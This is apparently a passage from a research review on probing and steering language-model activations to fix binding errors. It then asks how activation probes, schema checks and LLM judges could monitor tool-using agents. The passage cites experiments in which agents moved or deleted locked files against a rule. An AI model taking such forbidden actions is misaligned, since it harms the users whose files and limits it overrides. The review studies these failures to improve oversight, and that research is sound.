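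They attribute the gains to the shorter distance between the binding and the question, but that can't be the whole explanation, at least in a more natural task where the models read notes and chose among several options. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the binding raised accuracy from 43 to 60 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82 to 100 percent for Gemma-2-9b-it. But Gemma also improved from 33 to 100 percent with no filler. Without the restatement, it had declined to answer 49 percent of those questions, so the restatement seems to have helped it give an answer at all, as well as find the right one.

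Restating the binding did not always have this effect. When asked about the first of three values after 2,048 tokens of filler, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still got only 0.3 percent of the answers right. Karim and colleagues found that it no longer output any of the candidate values, even when reminded of the right one.

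## Why do similar corrections fail on other kinds of error?

The binding repair steers the model towards the value that a probe reads for each question. In several studies from 2026, most edits meant to correct other errors, such as faulty reasoning and wrong medical answers, had little effect or lowered accuracy. Most of the failed edits pushed every run from "wrong" towards "right" without specifying which answer was right. Edits built separately for each question worked much better, but building them required the correct answers.

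### Steering away from "wrong"

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models write out solutions to maths problems. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of each solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for the confidence the model stated when asked.

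To correct errors, they scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1 and used the result, ŵ, as an error direction. During generation, they changed the activation h to

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along ŵ. Larger values reverse its sign, so α = 8 multiplies it by −7. Accuracy rose from 0.53 to at most 0.56 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.60 to at most 0.64 in Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest edit lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 0.47.

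The error direction is the same for every problem. If a model is about to write 12 and the right answer is 15, moving its activations away from the error direction doesn't raise the probability of 15 any more than that of 14.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar failure with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Steering along the probe's direction corrected none of them in any of the seven models. In models with more than 410 million parameters, output confidence detected hallucinations better than the probe did. Unlike output confidence, the probe could give a warning before the model generated its first token.

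Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested a much larger set of edits on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions. The edits targeted an error Liu calls overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least 60 percent of sampled attempts but reaches a wrong answer in a long chain of reasoning. The 29 configurations included average differences between correct and incorrect runs, the probe's weight vector, several directions at once, edits to several layers at once, and vectors taken from activations before the response begins. None reliably raised accuracy. For example, steering along directions matched to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

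The edits changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but in two of these they introduced at least twice as many errors as they corrected. Liu also used the same code to steer the model's refusals successfully, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

Liu favors the explanation that the overthinking direction overlaps with activity the model needs in order to answer at all. About 88 percent of the average error direction was common to the three types of error in the study. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu acknowledges that the results would be the same if the direction were itself a necessary part of correct reasoning.

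The signal was also weak. The overthinking probe was right 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for always choosing the more common class, and it found only 34 percent of the overthinking cases. But the weak signal can't be the whole explanation, because a stronger probe, which separated overthinking from correct runs with 81.5 percent accuracy, led to a gain of only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

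### What an edit breaks

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent action. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated the hazardous messages from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written responses identified only 65 of the 144 hazards.

The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that represents named medical concepts in a separate layer, and changed the concepts linked to hazards. The second changed features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-7B. The other two were close variants of each other: both took the average difference between Qwen's activations on detected and missed hazards and added it to the model's activations, but at neighbouring layers.

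| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Average difference, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Average difference, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones, so the corrections in the first row probably come from disturbing the model. Basu and colleagues suggest that editing the autoencoder features had no effect because later layers compensated. But clamping random features also had no effect, so the edit may have been too weak.

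At layer 23 and strength 5, steering along the average difference corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while a random direction corrected 3 and lost 9, so the effect was specific to the chosen direction. However, this comparison covers only hazards. A model that called every message urgent would correct all the missed hazards and lose none, so the net gain doesn't show whether steering improved the model's judgement or just made it more cautious.

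The gap between the probe and the responses is also smaller than it first appeared. Basu and colleagues used keywords to decide whether a response identified a hazard, and a refined version of this check raised the share that Qwen identified from 45.1 to 72.9 percent. By the refined count, Qwen had identified about half of the 79 hazards originally counted as missed.

### Choosing another answer instead

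Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the probe could choose among several attempts. The models wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the probe was used to select the one least likely to be wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, at least one solution was right on 88 percent of the problems. The probe's choice was right on 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice was right slightly less often than a random one.

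The probe's AUROC of 0.953 comes from comparing solutions to different problems, where a probe can do well by detecting which problems are hard. Selecting a solution requires comparing solutions to the same problem. In that comparison, the probe's average scores for right and wrong solutions differed by only 0.55 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-3B, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

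Asking the models to revise their solutions lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Even when the experimenters asked for revisions only to solutions they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by only 1 point.

On the medical questions, taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7 percent. Using a probe to choose among the ten gave 70.7 percent. The model could therefore often produce the right answer, and sampling more answers was a better way to find it than steering, though it took ten times as much compute.

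### Is it easier to cause an error than to correct one?

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated continuations. Akarlar then copied activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, at the step where the runs first diverged.

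Copying activations from a hallucinated run into a correct one caused a hallucination in 87.5 percent of trials at the most effective layer and in 68.5 percent on average across layers. Copying from a correct run into a hallucinated one corrected the hallucination in 33.3 percent of trials at the best layer and in 16.0 percent on average. Sampling again without an edit gave a correct answer 10.4 percent of the time. Akarlar compares a hallucination to a basin that a run enters easily but rarely leaves. Copying activations at four steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent, so longer edits seemed to help.

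If only about one run in ten is correct on these prompts, part of the asymmetry may arise simply because a disturbed correct run returns to what the model usually writes. Akarlar's controls all start from hallucinated runs, so they don't show how often an unrelated disturbance would make a correct run hallucinate. Each condition also has only 24 trials. The paper gives the correction rate for a single edit at layer 20 as 12.5, 29.2 and 33.3 percent in different places, a spread as large as the effect of the longer edit.

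Yuan and colleagues also copied activations from correct solutions into new attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the activations lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.35, and mixing the two sets equally lowered it to zero. They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But an edit that makes the output incoherent is poor evidence about the signal, because it also disrupts the rest of the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47. These figures would fit a test of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems.

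### Edits built for one question

Copying activations worked much better in Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They gave a model each of 1,319 maths word problems twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied the activation at a single token of the reasoning into the last position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

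Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6 percent of the problems with reasoning and 8.7 percent without. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one copied activation led to the right answer, including 205 of the 211 that the model had got wrong with reasoning.

The 99.5 percent figure counts a problem as solved if any attempt worked, and a chain of 170 tokens allows about 2,700 attempts in this model. A user could not obtain that accuracy, because recognising the successful attempts requires knowing the right answer. When the original reasoning was wrong, the median share of attempts that worked was 8.1 percent.

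The copied activations often helped by making the model write out its reasoning again. When it wrote a full solution after the edit, it was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent when it gave only a final answer. Simply disturbing the answer-only run can have some of the same effect. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 percent of these replacements still led to the right answer.

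A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combines these activations into one edit per question. The researchers averaged the activations that had produced the right answer, c⁺, and those that had not, c⁻. They then pointed the last activation of the answer-only prompt in the direction

c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

without changing its length. Across 25 tasks, mean accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 52 to 86 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and used the average instead, accuracy was 46 and 50 percent, no better than without an edit.

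Three of the tasks are close to state tracking because the model has to follow objects as people swap them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and number of objects | Answer only | Written reasoning | Question's own direction | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 | 33 | 63 | 86 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 16 | 58 | 72 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 16 | 45 | 56 | 18 |
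| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 | 27 | 82 | 85 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5 | 19 | 84 | 77 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 7 | 13 | 74 | 62 | 9 |

These directions probably contain information about the answer itself, because the researchers used the right answers to sort the activations. On a true-or-false task, pointing Llama's activation towards c⁻ lowered accuracy to 7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. An edit can push accuracy that far below chance only if it carries information about which answer is right. On arithmetic tasks, however, the model still wrote out intermediate steps, so the edits seem to do more than supply an answer.

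To use such an edit on a new question, a developer would have to find the direction without knowing the answer. The researchers trained a model to predict it from the answer-only prompt, but the predicted directions did not improve accuracy.

### A successful edit can mislead

An edit can change the answer as intended even if the model doesn't normally use the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how this can happen when activation patching replaces only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction.

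Suppose one layer's output has two coordinates, d and c. The coordinate d is 1 when a box holds a ring and −1 when it holds a coin, but later layers don't use it. The coordinate c can affect the answer, but it is 0 in both texts. The model gets the box's contents from a third number, r, which bypasses this layer and is also 1 for a ring and −1 for a coin. The model calculates r + 2c and answers "ring" if the result is positive and "coin" if it is negative.

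Copying the layer's whole output from the coin text into the ring text changes d to −1 and leaves c at 0. The result is still 1, so the model still answers "ring". This correctly shows that the layer does not determine the answer.

Now suppose the experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The layer's output is (1, 0) in the ring text and (−1, 0) in the coin text. The difference is (−2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding this to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), so the model calculates 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 and answers "coin". The edit changed the answer by activating c, which plays no role in either text, even though it looks as if the experimenter has found where the model stores the content of the box.

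One control is to copy the layer's whole output as well. If this has much less effect than copying a part of it, as in the example, the part is suspect. Another is to remove from the chosen direction any component that doesn't affect later layers. In the example, that leaves only c, and copying c has no effect because it is 0 in both texts. Copying a direction that the model really uses would still change the answer. A third control is to check whether the edited activation resembles any that the model produces without an edit. In the example, the model never produces the value (0, −1) by itself.

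Random directions are a weaker control because they would rarely activate an unused pathway that happens to control the answer. The random edits in the binding experiments therefore do not rule out this illusion. Mehrafarin and colleagues avoid this form of the illusion by copying whole activations, but an activation copied from a run with reasoning may still be unusual in a run where the model only gives an answer.

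Steering can fail for a related reason, when the probe reads a signal that later layers ignore, such as d.

A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to how correct and incorrect runs differ, because they are chosen to separate the two groups and may partly cancel noise. In the experiments with question-specific directions, the probes' weight vectors pointed in quite different directions from the average difference between activations in correct and incorrect runs. Yuan and colleagues and *Detection Without Correction* both steered along probe directions, which could have contributed to their failures. But Liu also tried steering along average differences, and this worked no better.

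### Which differences explain the results?

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table compares their main edits with the binding repair.

| Study | What the edit aims at | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding repair | The value that a probe reads for this question | Six tasks | Accuracy up by 0.168 on average |
| Yuan and colleagues | Less "wrong" | Open | Accuracy change from −0.06 to +0.04 |
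| Liu | Away from a type of error | Multiple choice | No reliable gain |
| Basu and colleagues | "Detected hazard" | Hazard or harmless, in free text | At best 19 corrected and 4 lost |
| Akarlar | A correct run of the same prompt | Open | At best 33.3 percent corrected |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* | A direction for this question, found with the right answer | Numbers, true or false, or multiple choice | Mean accuracy up by 39 and 34 points |

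The best-supported explanation is that **other kinds of error need a different target for each question**. In the experiment with question-specific directions, the model, the questions and the place of the edit stayed the same, and only the directions built for individual questions worked. However, averaging the directions also removes information about each answer, which could explain some of the difference. Liu found weaker evidence using a small neural network that calculated a different edit for each activation without being given the answer to the question. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104.

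One plausible explanation is that a probe that detects only that something is wrong can't supply the correct value to steer toward, but these studies do not test this separately. Basu and colleagues came closest, since their probe could distinguish hazards from harmless messages. But they steered along the difference between detected and missed hazards, which was only moderately similar to the direction that separated hazards from harmless messages (a cosine of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction).

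A probe can find the right answer more easily when there are few possible answers. Having few answers does not seem to be enough for a correction to work, since steering failed on multiple-choice medical questions. It is not always necessary either, because question-specific directions raised Llama's accuracy on open-ended maths problems from 9 to 86 percent. None of the studies varied the number of answers while keeping the rest of the task the same.

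The binding repair may work because it only has to change one token, while an edit to a chain of reasoning has to keep its effect through many further steps. Akarlar's results with longer edits fit this explanation, but they are very noisy. Other results count against it. The question-specific directions worked with a single edit before the response, even when the model then wrote out a calculation. Rotating the activation fully at every token instead lowered accuracy to 6 percent. Liu also tried vectors from before the response and found no reliable gain, so early information alone is not enough.

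An experimenter could use the binding task to test the first two explanations by steering along the average difference between all right and all wrong runs, instead of the difference between "ring" and "coin". Because the right object varies from trial to trial, this average should contain little information about any particular object. If this steering failed at the same layer where the specific edit succeeds, the choice of steering target would explain the failure, since the model, the task and the number of answers would be the same.

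## What would these methods add to monitoring an agent while it works?

An agent acts on its answers, so a binding error can do damage before anyone reads the output. Ordinary software can catch many tool errors without reading activations, by checking whether a call is well formed and whether the files it names are in the right state. A probe could help when a call is valid but concerns the wrong file or person, and only the conversation shows which one the user meant. The closest experiments so far did not test binding probes on such calls. They found that wrong arguments can be detected from activations with moderate accuracy, and that an agent can act wrongly even when it has been given the correct state.

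### Errors that pass the other checks

Suppose a user tells an agent that contract_v3.pdf is for Alice and contract_v5.pdf is for Bob, and later asks it to send Alice her contract. Sending her contract_v5.pdf would be a misbinding. Sending her contract_v3.pdf would be a stale binding if the user had swapped the two files in the meantime.

A schema check compares each call with the list of available tools and the arguments they accept. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. The models made 322 invalid calls, including calls to tools that did not exist and calls with arguments of the wrong type. The check rejected them all, as expected, because Iyer used the same list of tools to decide which calls were invalid. Models invented a tool 34 times when the tools were only described in the prompt,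 but 3 times when the programming interface enforced the call format.

Iyer also identifies an error that no schema check can catch, in which a model chooses the wrong tool but its arguments happen to fit that tool. Such a call is wrong only because the user intended something else. Confusing the two contracts is the same kind of error, since both files exist and either is a valid argument.

Replaying the log catches errors about anything the environment records, so a monitor doesn't need a probe for those facts. In the file-lock task, where an agent has to work out from a series of announced switches which files are locked, Mouseli and Moayedi recovered every lock state exactly by replaying the events. Returning the last stated value had a balanced accuracy of 0.76, close to that of the linear probes. The probes scored 0.92 to 0.96 just after the text had stated a value, but 0.55 to 0.70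 five turns later.

In the contract example, though, the log shows only that both files exist. Which one belongs to Alice appears only in the user's messages.

| Error | Schema check | Log replay |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that does not exist | Catches it | Not needed |
| Moving a locked file | Misses it | Catches it |
| Sending Alice the file that a message assigned to Bob | Misses it | Misses it |
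| Sending Alice her old file after a message assigned her a new one | Misses it | Misses it |

It is hard to say how common the last two errors are. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, used language models to classify failures on existing tests. They counted failures caused by the model acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a relevant fact that was in its context. These made up 63.5 percent of 200 failures on shopping tasks, 38.5 percent on search tasks and 19.0 percent on travel planning. The category is broader than stale bindings because it also covers rules and constraints. Human annotators assigned fewer failures to it than the classifying models did, so Fan and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds.

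### A second model that reads the text

A developer could also ask another language model whether each argument is right. This doesn't require access to the agent's activations, so it is the main alternative to a probe when bindings exist only in prose.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges. Judges are often given only the last few steps, with long tool results cut short, to reduce cost. In one example, an agent correctly copied a vehicle ID from a search result of 8,560 characters. All four judges in this example received only the first 1,000 characters, which did not include the ID, and gave the agent a low score.

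In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues varied only the position of the correct value in a list of eight entries. When the judges could see the correct entry, their AUROC for telling right arguments from wrong ones was between 0.92 and 1.00. When the correct entry had been cut off and a wrong one was still visible, the AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, which means the judges tended to prefer the visible wrong value. Three judges also received the full history, and their AUROC recovered to at least 0.98.

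Apart from the problem of truncation, judges often rejected a correct default value even when the tool's description stated it. Ma and colleagues therefore had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's proposed value, and write down what each argument should be and why. With this reference, the AUROC on the test with the hidden entry was at least 0.98 for all four judges. On a benchmark with several steps and long tool results, the reference raised the strongest judge's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95, while giving that judge the full history without a reference raised it only to 0.85.

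A judge that relies on a reference also inherits its mistakes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, the judges' AUROC on two benchmarks fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.43 and 0.78. If the model that writes the reference confuses Alice's file with Bob's, the judge will probably approve the misbinding.

An agent can track changing facts by keeping an explicit record in text. Fan and colleagues built a system that extracts facts from each message, marks replaced ones as outdated, and flags anything that depended on them. On their test of changing facts, one model's accuracy was 0.363 with this system and 0.205 with the best alternative, so most answers were still wrong. A simpler version, which organises the current facts just before the model answers, raised the accuracy of six existing memory systems by 32 to 67 percentage points. A control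 with the same length and cost suggests that 15 to 32 of those points came from organising the facts rather than from the extra text.

Neither study compared its method with a probe. A probe might still catch cases where the agent has encoded the right file but writes the wrong one, and it takes far less compute than having another model read the whole history.

### A correct reading does not make the action safe

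Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether a perfect reading of the state would be enough to predict a safe action. They counted a violation whenever the agent tried to move or delete a locked file that was still in its original folder, and divided the violations by all attempts on files in that folder. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of attempts when it wrote commands directly and in 1.4 to 2.3 percent when it reasoned before each command. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 15.2 percent of attempts when writing commands directly and in 3.4 to 4.8 percent when reasoning first.

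To test whether reasoning helped only by supplying the correct state, they inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command in 400 saved prompts per model. The table below shows how many attempts broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Accurate state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
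| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

With the state table, both models answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, yet Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32 percent of its attempts. Its total number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because it checked files' status less often (18 commands instead of 155) and issued more commands to move files (148 instead of 79).

The same problem arose without the table. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last stated value was "locked" and no switch had changed it since. The model tried to move these files even though its answers about such files were nearly perfect in the saved prompts.

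Activation patching suggests one reason. Mouseli and Moayedi used pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked at the start. After each history, they either asked about the lock or prompted the model for a command. They patched one layer and one group of positions at a time and measured how much of the output difference each patch reproduced.

In the middle layers, the answer about the lock depended mostly on the tokens of the question, while the command depended more on the rest of the history. Patching that history reproduced up to 57 percent of the difference in the command for Qwen3-8B and 39 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The same pattern appeared when the lock had switched once and both outputs followed the outdated value. In that case, patching the history reproduced 81 and 86 percent of the difference in the command, and patching the question reproduced 74 and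 83 percent of the difference in the answer. So a monitor that asks the agent about a file and probes its activations on the question may read a result that the action does not use.

The agent also has to use the state to choose a permitted command. Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the lock value in the model's finished reasoning, and this changed whether the model moved the file in only one case. When they instead replaced the whole text with reasoning written for the other lock value, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. The command seems to depend more on the conclusions and plan in the reasoning than on any single statement about the state.

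A state readout is therefore more useful for detecting conflicts with the agent's next action than for showing that the action is safe. If the readout is "locked" and the agent is about to move the file, the mismatch is a good reason to stop. In this task, replaying the log would give the same warning more reliably.

### Detecting wrong arguments from activations

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, looked for tool errors in models' activations. Their system, PRISMS, detects three kinds of error: calling a tool when none is suitable, failing to call one that is needed, and calling a suitable tool with wrong arguments. They tested it on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using errors that the models made on their own.

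The detector is a linear probe on selected neurons in the MLP layers. To detect wrong arguments, it averages each neuron's activity over the whole call after the model has written it but before the tool runs. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90. On Qwen3-4B it reached 0.886, slightly better than two earlier methods that used far more of the activations (0.856 and 0.869). When the model reasoned first, this rose to 0.934. Equally large random sets of neurons worked almost as well, so the information seems to be spread widely through the network.

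Ke and colleagues also steered whether a model called a tool. When they did this only after the detector predicted an error, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1 to 2.6 percent on average, and the share of correct calls when a tool was needed rose from 68.9 to 83.1 percent. But steering did not change how often the model passed wrong arguments. This fits the results for other kinds of error, where steering a model away from errors in general usually failed to produce the right answer.

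Some of the wrong arguments were probably misbindings, but the study does not show how many, because it counts any argument whose value differs from the reference as an error. An invented number and the wrong person's address therefore fall into the same category. The calls also come from single requests, so the test provides little evidence about bindings that change over a long task. The probe gives only a probability of error, so in the contract example it might flag contract_v5.pdf without indicating that contract_v3.pdf is the right file.

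### When a correction breaks other decisions

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studies an earlier decision, whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. A classifier checks the model's activations for a particular error, such as calling a tool when the model should decline. If it finds that error, the model runs again with a steering vector for it.

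On Phi-3.5-mini, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The classifier flagged 200 errors, of which steering corrected 107, turned 46 into a different error and left 47 unchanged. It also flagged 93 decisions that were already right, and steering made 52 of them wrong. Even when the classifier's confidence threshold was raised to 0.9, steering made more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to wrong.

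Steering worked better on Qwen3-8B, where it corrected 38 of 87 errors of one type, turned 14 into a different error, and broke no correct decisions. But the classifier had flagged only six correct decisions, so the true rate at which steering breaks them could be as high as 39 percent. Adjusting the model's output scores instead of its activations corrected 37 errors and turned 21 into different ones. Activation steering may have had fewer side effects, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

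Li and Li set their criteria for a successful repair before running the final test on three models, and only Qwen3-8B met them. The average effects for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were positive but too uncertain to meet the criteria. In earlier tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the chosen direction was not clearly better than random directions.

These are errors in choosing what to do, not in binding, but the breakdown would also be useful for evaluating a binding repair. After an edit to its binding representations, an agent with ten files could move from one wrong file to another, and counting only the changed calls would make this look like progress.

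### A possible monitor, step by step

The following monitor is a construction from these studies. None of them built or tested it as a whole.

1. **Use ordinary checks first.** The monitor checks each call against the schema and replays the log. If either reveals an error, it rejects the call without using a probe.

2. **Find the arguments that depend on prose.** In the contract example, this is the file name. The monitor lists the candidates, here contract_v3.pdf and contract_v5.pdf.

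3. **Read the activations just before the argument.** The agent has already written that the recipient is Alice and is about to write the file name. The probes in *Legible Failures* also took their reading just before the attribute. If the call puts the file name before the recipient, the monitor has to change the order or take its reading later. If the agent reasons before acting, the reading comes after the reasoning.

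4. **Compare the reading with the call.** The monitor lets the agent finish the call but does not run it. If the probe confidently reads contract_v3.pdf and the call contains contract_v5.pdf, the signed disagreement score gives a strong warning. The monitor should combine this score with the entropy of the model's output, which was about as good a detector on synthetic lists.

5. **Treat changed bindings separately.** If a later message has changed whose file is whose, agreement between the probe and the call is weak evidence, because both may have missed the change. The monitor can ask another model to read the full history and work out the right file without seeing the agent's call.

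6. **Match the response to the possible harm.** If the agent only wants to read a file, the monitor can log the warning and let it continue. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as sending or deleting a file, it pauses the agent, shows it the relevant messages in order, and has it reason again. If the doubt remains, it asks the user.

7. **Edit activations only where tests support it.** A developer would first have to measure, for that model and layer, how many correct calls the edit breaks.

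Pausing to reason again is the best default in step 6 because restating a fact may not be enough. Adding the decoded binding to the text improved answers to simple questions, but an accurate state table did not make Mouseli and Moayedi's agents reliably safe. Reasoning again does not always prevent errors either. In one experiment, the agent had a note from an earlier turn that a file was unlocked, and an event then locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases without new reasoning and in 21 with it.

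In all 21 cases, the same file had switched at least once before, and the agent seems to have confused the two events. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each event with the command it followed, such errors fell from 26 to 13 of 75 in a repeated run. The monitor should therefore show both the content of each message and when it arrived.

Step 3 is the least certain, because existing binding probes cannot read new file names. A probe could instead identify where in the text the right file appears, but models represent the middle positions in long lists poorly. Someone would have to test this on real agent transcripts before the other steps could help much.

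### Most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 percent of an agent's calls contain a binding error, and a monitor flags 80 percent of those calls and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 calls, it would flag 80 of the 100 with errors and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14 percent, would be real.

In general, if e is the error rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

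e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)

For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.8 percent. If only one call in 1,000 were wrong and f stayed at 5 percent, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be real. False alarms also add up over a long task. If f is 5 percent and false alarms are independent, an agent that makes 20 correct calls has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one.

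These assumptions are optimistic compared with PRISMS's results. If the scores of right and wrong calls are normally distributed with the same spread, detecting 80 percent of errors with a 5 percent false alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.96. A detector with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90 would catch only about 45 to 57 percent of errors at the same false alarm rate.

If an alarm only makes the agent reconsider a call, the extra work is a second attempt at about 6 percent of calls. If it triggers an edit, the result could be worse than having no monitor. At the rates Li and Li found for flagged decisions in Phi-3.5-mini, editing all 575 calls would correct about 43 errors and break about 277 correct calls.

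Such a probe would most plausibly serve as a filter that takes little compute and runs before a slower check. Suppose another model reads the full history for each of the 575 flagged calls, and it also detects 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct calls. If its mistakes are independent of the probe's, 64 real alarms and about 25 false ones remain, so 72 percent of the alarms are real. The slower model checks 575 calls instead of 10,000, but the two checks together miss 36 of the 100 errors. In practice, they would probably miss more of the same errors and raise more of the same false alarms, because confusing text is difficult for both.

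A good AUROC also does not show that acting on the alarms helps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for agents, cites earlier work in which a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower an agent's success rate once its warnings triggered interventions. A developer therefore has to measure both how well the monitor ranks errors and how often the agent completes its task with and without the monitor.

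### Access, cost and use in practice

A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually receives the text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but not the activations. It could check schemas, replay logs and ask a second model, but it would need the provider's help to use a probe.

Probing takes little computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 5,120 numbers in its residual stream, a linear probe that chooses among 25 values performs about 128,000 multiplications. The model performs roughly 13 billion to process a single token, so the probe adds about 0.001 percent for each token it reads. Steering takes more computation because Li and Li's method detects the error at a later layer than the one it edits, so the model has to process the input a second time.

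Collecting labelled examples is likely to take more work. A developer needs calls with known errors to train the probe, choose a layer and set the threshold. Updating the model can make the probe less accurate, as it did in the OLMo experiment, so the developer would have to recheck the probe after every update.

Some developers are already working on probes for practical use, but to detect misuse rather than state-tracking errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's Gemini models, discusses probes as a detection method that takes little compute. Probes reuse activations that the model has already computed, while a text classifier has to process the output with another model. The paper also mentions research on probes that detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent.

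A probe for misuse can look for the same kind of content in every conversation, but a binding monitor has to determine which file or person the agent's representations refer to, and the answer changes with every task. Success in detecting misuse shows that probes can use little enough compute to run in large systems, but it is little evidence that they can detect when an agent has confused two contracts. In 2026, no developer seems to have reported a probe that checks bindings in a deployed agent.
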